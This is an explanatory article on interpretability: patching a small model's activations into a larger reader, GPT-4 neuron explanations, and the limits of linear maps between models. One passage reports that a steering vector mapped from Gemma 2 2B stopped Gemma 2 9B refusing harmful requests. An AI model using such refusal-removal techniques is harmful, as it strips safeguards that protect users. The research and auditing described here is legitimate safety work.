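# When a larger model's reading of a smaller model's representations becomes unreliable

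## How one model reads another's activations

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a starting list. The model then processes these lists in a series of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token from the previous lists. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the list at "Wales" incorporates information from the words before it over successive layers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

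An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. The list often contains thousands of numbers, and a person can't tell what they represent by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to find out, partly because a model's output does not show everything the model has computed. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) study an artificial case of this in *Activation Oracles*. Some of their test models had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples, to give users hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word, so an auditor has to get it from inside the model.

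The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect a model's activations on texts with known labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the label. But each probe is limited to one question, and researchers must choose that question and its possible answers in advance.

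A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks down activations without being given a question about them. It is based on the idea that a model stores properties of its input as features, which are directions in the space of possible activations. The further an activation points along the direction for Texas, the more strongly the model represents Texas. Models seem to have more features than an activation has numbers, so the directions overlap and a single number rarely stands for one thing. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training doesn't label the directions, so a person or another model has to label them afterwards.

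Features matter because the model uses them, and experimenters can check this by changing them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount a case from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, which answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature for Texas on the way to that answer and put one for California in its place, and the answer became "Sacramento". (The features came from a more transparent stand-in that the experimenters had trained to imitate the model, but the changed answer came from the model itself.)

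### Three routes to a description

Probes return labels, and SAEs return weighted lists of directions. Researchers use a second language model, the reader, to describe the activations of the model under study, the target, in sentences. The reader can be a copy of the target, a related model, or a much larger model. The reason to use a larger reader is that a small target may hold information in its activations that it can't describe well.

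One method gives the reader text instead of the activations themselves. Researchers run many texts through the target and select the passages that most strongly activate a single neuron (one unit of a layer, which outputs one number) or a single SAE feature. They then show the reader those passages and ask what they have in common. OpenAI did this in 2023, using GPT-4 to interpret the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2.

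In patching, researchers copy an activation from the target's run, convert it to fit the reader using a function called a map, and write it over one of the reader's own activations while the reader is processing a different prompt. The reader then continues that prompt as usual and needs no special training.

The third route does train the reader to accept activations as input alongside text. The activation oracle built by Karvonen and colleagues receives activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt, together with a question such as whether the text was positive. It learns to answer from about a million examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other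 to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

Most of these trained readers are no larger than their targets. Each oracle of Karvonen and colleagues reads the model it started from, or fine-tuned versions of that model, and both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) is an exception. It puts a trained adapter in front of a shared reader, which can then take activations from models of other families and sizes. But earlier work on patching was the first to directly test reading a small model with a larger one.

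### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave patching a general form. An experimenter runs the target on some text and picks one activation from that run, by token and by layer. Five settings then determine what happens to it:

- The prompt on which the reader runs. To get a description of a person or thing, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used three names with their descriptions (one was "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor") followed by a bare "x".
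- The position in that prompt where the activation goes, which in this case is the "x".
- The map that converts the activation.
- The reading model.
- The layer of the reader at which the replacement happens.

The reader processes its prompt normally up to the chosen layer. There the experimenter overwrites the activation at "x" with the converted one and lets the reader carry on. If the activation came from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and carries enough about her, the reader completes the pattern with a description of Diana. The original text never enters the reader's run, so anything about Diana in the output came either through that one vector or from the reader. (Anyone who goes to the paper should know that its "source model" is the target and its "target model" is the reader.)

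When a model reads itself, the map can leave the vector as it is. Between two different models that does not work, because the vectors may differ in length and the same number in the same place need not mean the same thing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore used an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant:

f(h) = Ah + b

Here h is the target's activation for a text, and h′ is the reader's activation for the same text. A and b come from a linear regression on 10,000 text samples from the Pile, a large public corpus. The regression picks the A and b that minimize the sum of ‖Ah + b − h′‖² over all samples, so the fitted map predicts the reader's activation for a text from the target's.

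Much of the paper concerns models that read their own activations, and those results show what the method can do without a second model. Vicuna 13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), read its own activations for Diana layer by layer. From the first two layers it produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. From layers 4 and 5 it produced descriptions of royal titles, and only from layer 6 did it describe Diana herself. A probe would be unlikely to find the intermediate answers, because nobody would have thought to include them among its labels.

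Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared patching with probes on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that again read itself. The task was to extract a fact about a subject, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency, from the activation at the subject's name. Patching did significantly better on six of twelve kinds of fact and significantly worse on one. For chief executives, it got 47.8% right, compared with 5.0% for the probe. The scoring somewhat favours patching, because a reading counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of output for at least one choice of the reader's layer, while the probe had to rank the right answer first. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little to train a probe on.

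The same experiments showed that patching can go wrong even within a single model. Over the first six layers, Vicuna 13B's readings of "Paris Hilton" go from a kind of pasta to Hilton Hotels to the socialite. From layer 7 onward, the output describes the letter "x" as a placeholder for a variable. By then the replacement happens too late in the run, because the reader's lower layers have already processed the placeholder as an "x" and later tokens can still use the result. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and they suspect it explains why their descriptions get better over roughly the first five layers and then slowly get worse.

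### A 7B model read by a 13B model

In the small-to-large trials, Ghandeharioun and colleagues only paired models from the same family, Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B and Pythia 6.9B with Pythia 12B (Pythia is a family of open research models).

One trial tested whether the larger model could recover the smaller model's next-token prediction from an activation in an intermediate layer. The larger model's prompt consisted of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the experimenter patches in. At the best combinations of layers, the larger model's top token matched the smaller model's prediction about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. The best results came from patching into an early layer of the larger model or pairing layers at similar depths. An affine map can therefore transfer much of the information about the prediction between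 models in the same family, but even the best layer pairs gave the wrong top token in roughly 20% to 30% of cases.

The other trial repeated the Diana experiment on 400 subjects from a question set called PopQA, the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular. The score measured how much the wording of the reader's description overlapped with Wikipedia's short description. With Vicuna 7B as the target, a 13B reader generally did better than the 7B model reading itself, for both popular and obscure subjects. With Pythia, a larger reader was less effective. The 6.9B model already did better than the 12B model when each read itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the larger Pythia favors producing output over processing its input.

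By 2024, a larger reader had helped in one model family but not in another, and further tests of larger readers came later. The Vicuna result also leaves open how much of the improvement came from information in the activation. Wikipedia can be used to check what is true of Paris Hilton, but not what Vicuna 7B has stored about her. A 13B reader that got little more than her name from the activation could still score higher by writing a good entry from its own training.

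Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch keep computing and can add information that the activation did not hold. A successful reading therefore shows only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help of those later layers. When a model reads itself, those layers are at least part of the model under study, but a larger reader's layers belong to a different model, which probably stores more facts.

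### What makes a reading reliable

A reading is reliable only if the description is true of the target and would have been different if the relevant content of the activation had been different.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes three kinds of truth that "true of the target" can refer to: truths about the input text, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the model's whole computation, such as what it plans to do. Anyone can check a claim about the input against the transcript. The other two kinds are the reason to look inside a model, and they are much harder to check.

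The second condition is there because a description can be true by luck. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use the example of a person named Alice and her country of origin. Suppose the target has learned that Alice comes from Norway, its activation at her name contains that fact, and the reader answers "Norway". The reader may have found the country in the activation, or it may have found only the name and learned the country in its own training. The answer is true of the target in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. If the target had learned "Sweden" instead, a reader that used the country in the activation would answer "Sweden", but one that used only the name would still answer "Norway".

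*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on fine-tuned copies of a model, each with its own secret word to hint at. When three copies processed the same text, a reader trained only on the original model's activations gave three different answers. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

Dependence on the activation is not enough either. In its summary of the activation-oracle work, Anthropic imagines a target that has picked up several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at guessing demographics might combine them itself and report "Irish". Removing the clues from the activation would change the answer, so the second condition holds, but the answer is still false as an account of what the target had concluded.

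All of these failures can occur when a model reads itself or a close copy, but a larger reader can also fail in other ways. The map between the models may lose part of the activation, leaving the reader to fill the gap with something plausible. The larger model may also lack a counterpart to one of the smaller model's features, meaning a feature that responds to the same inputs and plays the same part in the computation. In that case, even a good map can't match the concept to a feature in the larger model. Or the two models may have learned from different data, so that the reader adds facts and associations that the smaller model never learned.

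## Explaining a small model's neurons from example texts

When the larger model explains neurons from example texts, it reads ordinary passages with the smaller model's activations written as numbers next to the tokens. It never receives an activation vector, so it needs no map between the two models.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used this method to describe 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The neurons come from its 48 MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately), which have 6,400 neurons each. The reader was GPT-4. OpenAI has not published its size, but *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), repeats an estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters. If that estimate is right, the reader was roughly a thousand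 times larger than the target.

### Explain, simulate and score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of each neuron based on the five excerpts that activated it most strongly.

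Bills and colleagues then gave the description to a second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, together with excerpts that had no activations marked. The simulator had to predict, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The score is the correlation between these simulated activations s and the true activations a:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

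The sums run over all tokens, and s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The score doesn't depend on scale, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

For example, suppose a neuron activates on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". (EleutherAI, a research group, uses this example in a blog post, and Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 XL.) The reader describes the neuron as responding to the word "stop". With invented activations, and counting each word as one token, the result might look like this:

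| | Please | don't | stop | singing | now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The top of the formula comes to 60 and the bottom to √(80 × 46), or about 60.7, so the score is 0.99. But the description is too broad. If the test also includes "We reached the bus stop", the neuron stays at 0 throughout while the simulator predicts 10 for the last word. The score over all ten tokens drops to 0.63, so how good the description looks depends on which sentences the test includes.

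Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. The experimenters replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the target is running, and measure how far the target's next-token probabilities move. They compare this with the change they get from fixing the neuron at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated values) / (change with the average value)

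A score of 1 means that the simulated values leave the target's output unchanged, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant. Scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons this way takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Most neurons scored poorly

The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also fell sharply for larger target models.

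The average score rose only slowly as the explainer became more capable. GPT-4 still did worse than people, but people's descriptions also scored poorly, which suggests that the neurons are part of the problem. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them well.

Lee and colleagues found that some of a stronger explainer's advantage came from the prompt format. The original prompt listed every token with its activation on a separate line. On randomly chosen neurons of GPT-2 XL, GPT-3.5 scored 0.096 with this prompt and GPT-4 scored 0.121. When they instead gave the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, GPT-3.5 rose to 0.125 and GPT-4 stayed about the same, at 0.124. GPT-3.5's lower score with the original prompt was apparently due more to the layout than to the task. But the simulator was also a version of GPT-3.5, and it may have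 been too weak to use a finer description from GPT-4.

Bills and colleagues got much higher scores when they explained directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations, and repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this improvement comes from the procedure itself, which changes each direction to fit its description. The result shows that GPT-2 XL has directions that GPT-4 can describe, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them.

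### What the strongest examples leave out

The reader sees only a neuron's strongest examples, all from one collection of texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be. In that study, which predates the use of GPT-4 for this task, people interpreted BERT-base, a Google model with about 110 million parameters.

Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on sentences from the question site Quora. On a set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that described historical events and began with dates. On sentences from novels, it responded most strongly to characters taking documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each set of examples would support a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions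 would have nothing in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested whether this was typical, using four datasets with about 625,000 sentences in total. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

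Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whether or not the direction represents what they share. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator reporting 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

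Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within any single dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four. A description that is accurate for one dataset can therefore easily be wrong about the model.

An explanation based only on a neuron's strongest activations can also be incomplete, because the neuron may respond to something else when it activates more weakly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that single neurons in vision models had several roles that the top examples alone did not reveal.

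The reader also has to name the pattern, using its own concepts. Five passages usually have more than one thing in common, and a large model can recognize many themes that the small model may not represent. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give an example from Gemma 3 27B. The public database Neuronpedia, whose labels come from top examples, described one SAE feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The token that activated it most was always "forever". Meng and colleagues had trained a reader on such labels, and it produced the label "forever" when given the feature's direction instead of texts. They selected this case for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often labels are wrong.

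Using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator could hide such mistakes. If both instances understand a phrase in the same peculiar way, the phrase can predict activations well and still mislead a person. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which makes it unlikely that the two instances were relying on meanings people don't share. This result doesn't rule out descriptions that are too broad, since people can find those convincing too.

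### How often GPT-4's best descriptions were wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions that should have been the most reliable. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and Huang and colleagues put these into sentences to see whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its description (recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.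 Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was 0 when Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions contained real information. The researchers counted any activation above zero, which may have lowered recall for neurons with a clear main role and some background noise.

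Within the sample, a higher GPT-4 score did not go with a better F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear. But Huang and colleagues also show why the GPT-4 score can miss serious errors. It uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If a fraction p of the corpus contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

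1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. The wrong description would get a perfect score almost every time.

Even a description that predicts activations perfectly might name something the target model never uses. Huang and colleagues tested for this by copying activations from one run into another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to "2001".

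They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, swapping both single neurons and groups of neurons. These concepts cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. Swapping groups chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answers about as often as swapping random groups, except for numbers, where it changed them somewhat more often. Swapping groups chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens changed the answers far more often than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

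No single neuron changed the target's behavior as predicted in any task they tried. That alone would be weak evidence against the descriptions, because a model can spread a concept over many neurons and one swap may be too small to matter. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because the layer did contain neurons that affected the answers, and GPT-4's descriptions mostly didn't help find them.

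Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients.

### Newer work on SAE features

GPT-4 is long out of date, so these error rates do not measure what a current model would achieve. Researchers have also moved from neurons to SAE features, which are supposed to have one meaning each, and this has made the task larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that covering every feature in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, would take tens of millions of descriptions.

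Some of the progress comes from changes in how the explainer arrives at a description. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing their activations. Meng and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Han and colleagues that repeats this cycle of proposing, testing and refining for SAE features. For neurons with several meanings, *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the examples into groups, describes each group separately and scores each description on new data.

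Scoring has also improved, after researchers found that some scores measured very little. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) shows that many common metrics give the same score even after massive changes to the labels that mark which inputs contain a concept. Human evaluation often has a similar weakness. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) points out that crowdsourced studies typically show people only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

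Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a score that tests a description across the feature's whole activation range. For each feature, they sort inputs into low, medium and high activation groups, then show a judge model one input from each. The judge must rank the three by activation using only the description. Every question therefore includes all three levels, even if the feature rarely activates or has a few extreme values that would distort a fixed scale.

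The method was tested on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped high and medium activations. The new score rated the correct description higher for all 80. A score based on predicting activation levels, as in Bills and colleagues, did so for 67, and scores based only on whether a feature activates did so for at most 22. The new score was designed to catch this kind of error, so the test provides less evidence about how well it catches others, such as a description that holds in only one corpus.

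Zhang and Wang then scored features from more than 600 SAEs, including SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M. The judge got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give 16.7%. The gap is small, but it persisted on six SAEs when they tried two explainers with two judges, so it probably isn't specific to one explainer or judge. Descriptions of SAE features thus carry a good deal of information about when a feature activates, but are slightly worse for the features that contribute most.

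Meng and colleagues cite recent papers that found descriptions to be too broad, or to leave out how a feature affects the target model's output. McCann (2026) found that one description often fits many different features.

### How to test a description

A useful test has to include the cases that the original scoring left out. For the neuron described as responding to "stop", an experimenter could proceed as follows:

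- **Another corpus.** Score the description on texts unlike those that produced it, such as novels if the examples came from Wikipedia. If the score collapses, the description may fit the first corpus without fitting the model.
- **Weak activations.** Include texts that activate the neuron slightly or moderately. If the description works only for the strongest ones, the neuron probably has other roles.
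- **Near misses.** Write texts that fit the description but differ from the original examples, such as "bus stop", and texts that fall just outside it, such as "don't pause". If the neuron stays silent on the former, the description is too broad. If it activates on the latter, the description is too narrow.
- **Intervention.** Choose a task in which the answer depends on the concept, and copy the neuron's activation from a run with a different answer. If the description names something the target uses through this neuron, the answer should change accordingly.

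Each result needs a control. Pairing the description with random neurons gives a baseline for the scores, and testing random directions shows how easily the corpus alone produces patterns. For the intervention, the experimenter should also swap random neurons and neurons chosen only by their activations, as Huang and colleagues did. If swapping the described neuron has no effect, the experimenter can swap it together with others that respond to the same texts. An effect from the group would suggest that the target uses the concept but represents it across several neurons. If the group has no effect either, the description may still predict when the neuron activates, but there is no evidence that it explains the target's behavior in that task.

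## What is lost when activations are mapped into a larger model

Patching a small model's activations into a larger one, unlike showing it example texts, requires a map. Features get lost when the experimenter fits this map, even though the larger reader's activations contain more numbers than the target's. Copying the target's 768 numbers into the first 768 of the reader's 1,024 places and filling the rest with zeros would preserve all the information, but the reader couldn't use it, because its later layers respond to directions that acquired their roles during its own training. The map therefore has to send each feature to the direction the reader uses for it.

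### The least-squares map

Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their map by linear regression, predicting the reader's activation h′ from the target's activation h. With the averages subtracted from both, the constant drops out and only the matrix A remains to be found:

minimize E‖Ah − h′‖²

E stands for the average over texts. At the minimum, the remaining errors have no linear relationship with h, which means that E[(Ah − h′)hᵀ] = 0. Solving this for A gives

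A = Cov(h′, h) Cov(h, h)⁻¹

The first factor measures how each of the reader's activations varies with each of the target's. The second corrects for correlations among the target's activations.

Suppose that the target's activation is a sum of independent features, where feature i has strength sᵢ and direction uᵢ, and that there are no more features than numbers in the activation. The formula then gives

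A uᵢ = Cov(h′, sᵢ) / Var(sᵢ)

The map sends each feature to the direction the reader's activation tends to move when that feature gets stronger. If the reader's activation has no linear relationship with the feature, their covariance is 0 and the map deletes the feature.

In a finite sample, two unrelated quantities almost never have a correlation of exactly 0, and with 10,000 texts a chance correlation of about 0.01 is typical. The fitted map therefore turns a feature with no match in the reader into a very short vector in an arbitrary direction, which is probably too short to affect the reader's output. In real activations, where the directions of features overlap, the map can also turn such a feature into a weak version of the features it overlaps with. This is arguably worse than deleting the feature, because the reader may describe those other features instead.

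### A high R² can hide a lost feature

Experimenters usually judge a map by R², the share of the variance in the reader's activations that it predicts on unseen texts:

R² = 1 − E‖Ah − h′‖² / E‖h′‖²

Take a target with two independent features, a with a variance of 99 and b with a variance of 1. The reader has an exact copy of a. It has nothing that corresponds to b, but it does have an unrelated feature c with a variance of 1. The target's activation is (a, b) and the reader's is (a, c). The best map copies a. Since b is no help in predicting c, the map predicts the average of c, which is 0:

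(a, b) → (a, 0)

The only error is c, which accounts for 1 of the reader's total variance of 100. R² is therefore 0.99, even though the reader receives nothing about b.

The score would be the same if b had a variance of 1,000, because b doesn't appear in the formula. R² measures how much of the reader's activation the map predicts, which can be very different from how much of the target's activation the map preserves. R² can also be misleadingly low. If the reader had copies of a and b plus an unrelated feature with a variance of 900, the map would preserve everything in the target, but R² would be only 0.10.

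Variance is a poor guide to what a model uses, so losing even 1% of it can do harm. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Removing the variation along both did no damage to the model's predictions on a test passage. But keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which hold about 99% of it, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29.3 to 269.

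GPT-2 is an extreme case. The Qwen models that Quemy tested concentrate their variance in a middle layer instead, and Pythia 70M doesn't concentrate it in any layer. But where variance is this concentrated, a map can get a high R² by predicting one or two directions that the model barely uses.

### Other ways to lose a feature

Even if the reader has a counterpart to a feature, the map can miss it because the layers were poorly chosen. Models build up features over successive layers, so if the map goes from a late layer of the target to an early layer of the reader, the reader may not have computed the counterpart yet. The covariance is then close to 0, even though the reader represents the same thing in a later layer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) address this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by fixing a layer of the smaller model and searching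 for the layer of the larger model that correlates best with it.

A linear map also misses relationships that don't follow a straight line. Suppose the target stores the opinion in a review as a number from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the reader has a feature for strong opinions of either kind, equal to the square of that number. The target's number determines the reader's feature. But if positive and negative reviews are equally common and equally strong, the covariance between the number and the feature is 0, and the map can't use the number to predict the feature.

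A more flexible map could handle such cases, but the more the map can compute, the harder it is to tell whether a description reflects the target or the map. A similar problem arises when experimenters train a map to improve the receiving network's output without requiring it to match that network's activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that such maps tend to produce vectors unlike those the network normally processes, because these vectors improve the score. With this method, some layers appeared more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Maps that minimize the distance between activations did not have this problem.

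Some experimenters rescale the reader's activations to length 1 before fitting, so that the map only has to match their direction. The mapped vectors then have the wrong length for the reader. Later layers add their own outputs to the vector they receive, so if it is far too short, those outputs can soon outweigh it.

Finally, the map may be fitted to too few examples. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Fact-Checking* that if an activation has d numbers and a least-squares map is fitted to n examples, with n smaller than d, the map erases at least d − n dimensions, whatever they contain. This happens because the least-squares solution responds only to directions that occur in the fitting examples. With two examples in three dimensions, for instance, the map can match both examples perfectly and still delete everything along the third axis.

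Ahmad and colleagues themselves map activations from one language to another within a single model, to help it judge claims in languages other than English. They used 750 examples of at least 3,072 numbers each, so a least-squares map erases at least 2,322 dimensions. On average over eight models, such a map lowered the score for these judgments from 0.820 to 0.786 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A rotation plus a shift of the average, which can't delete anything, raised it to 0.853. They note that the erased dimensions held at most 1.7% of a new activation, so deletion alone doesn't explain the drop. The least-squares map also stretches and shrinks the directions it keeps. Still, 1.7% of an activation is enough to hold a feature like b.

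### The linear transferability hypothesis

How much a map loses in practice depends on how similar the two models are. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that when two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus a constant can approximately convert one model's activations at some layer into the other's at a corresponding layer, for any text of the kind they trained on.

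They reason that the data contains a universal set of features and that each model stores a compressed version of it. A map could then undo one model's compression and apply the other's. This works if both models activate the same features with the same strength, but that assumption rules out a feature like b, which only one of the models has. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how close the approximation has to be.

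Bello and colleagues tested this kind of mapping with steering vectors. To make one, an experimenter subtracts the model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another, such as harmful requests and harmless ones. Adding the result to the model's activations shifts its behavior in one direction or the other. They made vectors in Gemma 2 2B, mapped them into Gemma 2 9B using a map fitted on 10 million tokens, and compared their effects with those of vectors made in the 9B model itself. On 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, the average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. A mapped vector also stopped the 9B model from refusing harmful requests about as well as one made in the 9B model. They mapped layer 20 of the smaller model, about three quarters of the way through, to layer 20 of the larger one, less than halfway through, so the match doesn't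 seem to depend on choosing exactly the right layer.

This is good evidence that the map preserves some directions. But a steering vector is an average over many prompts, for a behavior that both models show. A reader has only a single activation, from which it must also recover features that are faint or specific to the target. When Chen and colleagues transferred vectors between the same two models to change the language of the answers, the vectors worked about as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average over languages would not show this difference, much as R² does not show the loss of b.

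Bello and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis holds when models differ greatly in size, such as 100 million and 70 billion parameters, or come from different families. They also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who got mixed or negative results with maps of this kind.

### Picking out the right text

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, studied five models from different families, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Four are transformers, the usual design for language models, and the fifth is Mamba, which processes text by a different mechanism. For each of the 20 ordered pairs, they fitted a least-squares map from the first model's activations to the second's on 128 short texts. They then used 32 other texts to test whether each mapped activation was closer to the second model's activation for the same text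 than to its activations for the other 31. In the last layer, this held 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. In the middle layers, accuracy averaged over the pairs fell to between 56% and 67%.

These results are impressive for maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries fitted on only 128 examples, but they also show that retrieval is an easy test. With so few examples, many maps fit equally well, and Ahmad and colleagues analyze the standard choice among them. When activations have 2,048 dimensions, that map must erase at least 1,920 of them. What remains can be enough to tell one text from 31 others, but recovering what the target has computed about the text requires more.

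The choice of fitting texts matters as well as their number. Gabriel and colleagues also built a common space for all five models by rotating each one's activations, and fitted it on ordinary English prose. For new kinds of English text, such as commands and lists, it picked the right text out of ten 90% of the time. For mathematical expressions it managed only 30%, against 10% for guessing. Code and text in other languages did badly at first too, but adding examples of them to the fitting texts raised accuracy from 45% to 84%. The models therefore did have matching structure there, which the original fit had missed. (With ten texts of each new kind, the exact percentages are uncertain.)

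### A good fit that did not help the reader

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether a larger model can reason with activations mapped from a smaller one. They mapped activations from layer 8 of Pythia 160M to layer 16 of Pythia 410M, at the same relative depth. The fit was good by the usual measures. On activations rescaled to length 1, R² was about 0.88, and the cosine similarity between predicted and true activations was about 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

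Both models then processed 396 multi-step reasoning questions, each with a text that contains the necessary facts. An output counted as correct if it contained the right answer as a complete word or phrase.

| Change at layer 16 of Pythia 410M | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Mapped activations added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
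| The same, stretched to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from the wrong questions | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

Adding mapped activations produced a small gain that is within the margin of error, and replacing the 410M model's own activations with them destroyed its performance. The mapped vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the model's own. Correcting the length helped very little, so the direction must have been wrong enough to matter. Even with a cosine of 0.97 and the right length, the mapped vector misses the true one by about 23% of that length. Mapped activations from the wrong questions did about as badly as those from the right ones, so there is no sign that the model used anything specific to the question.

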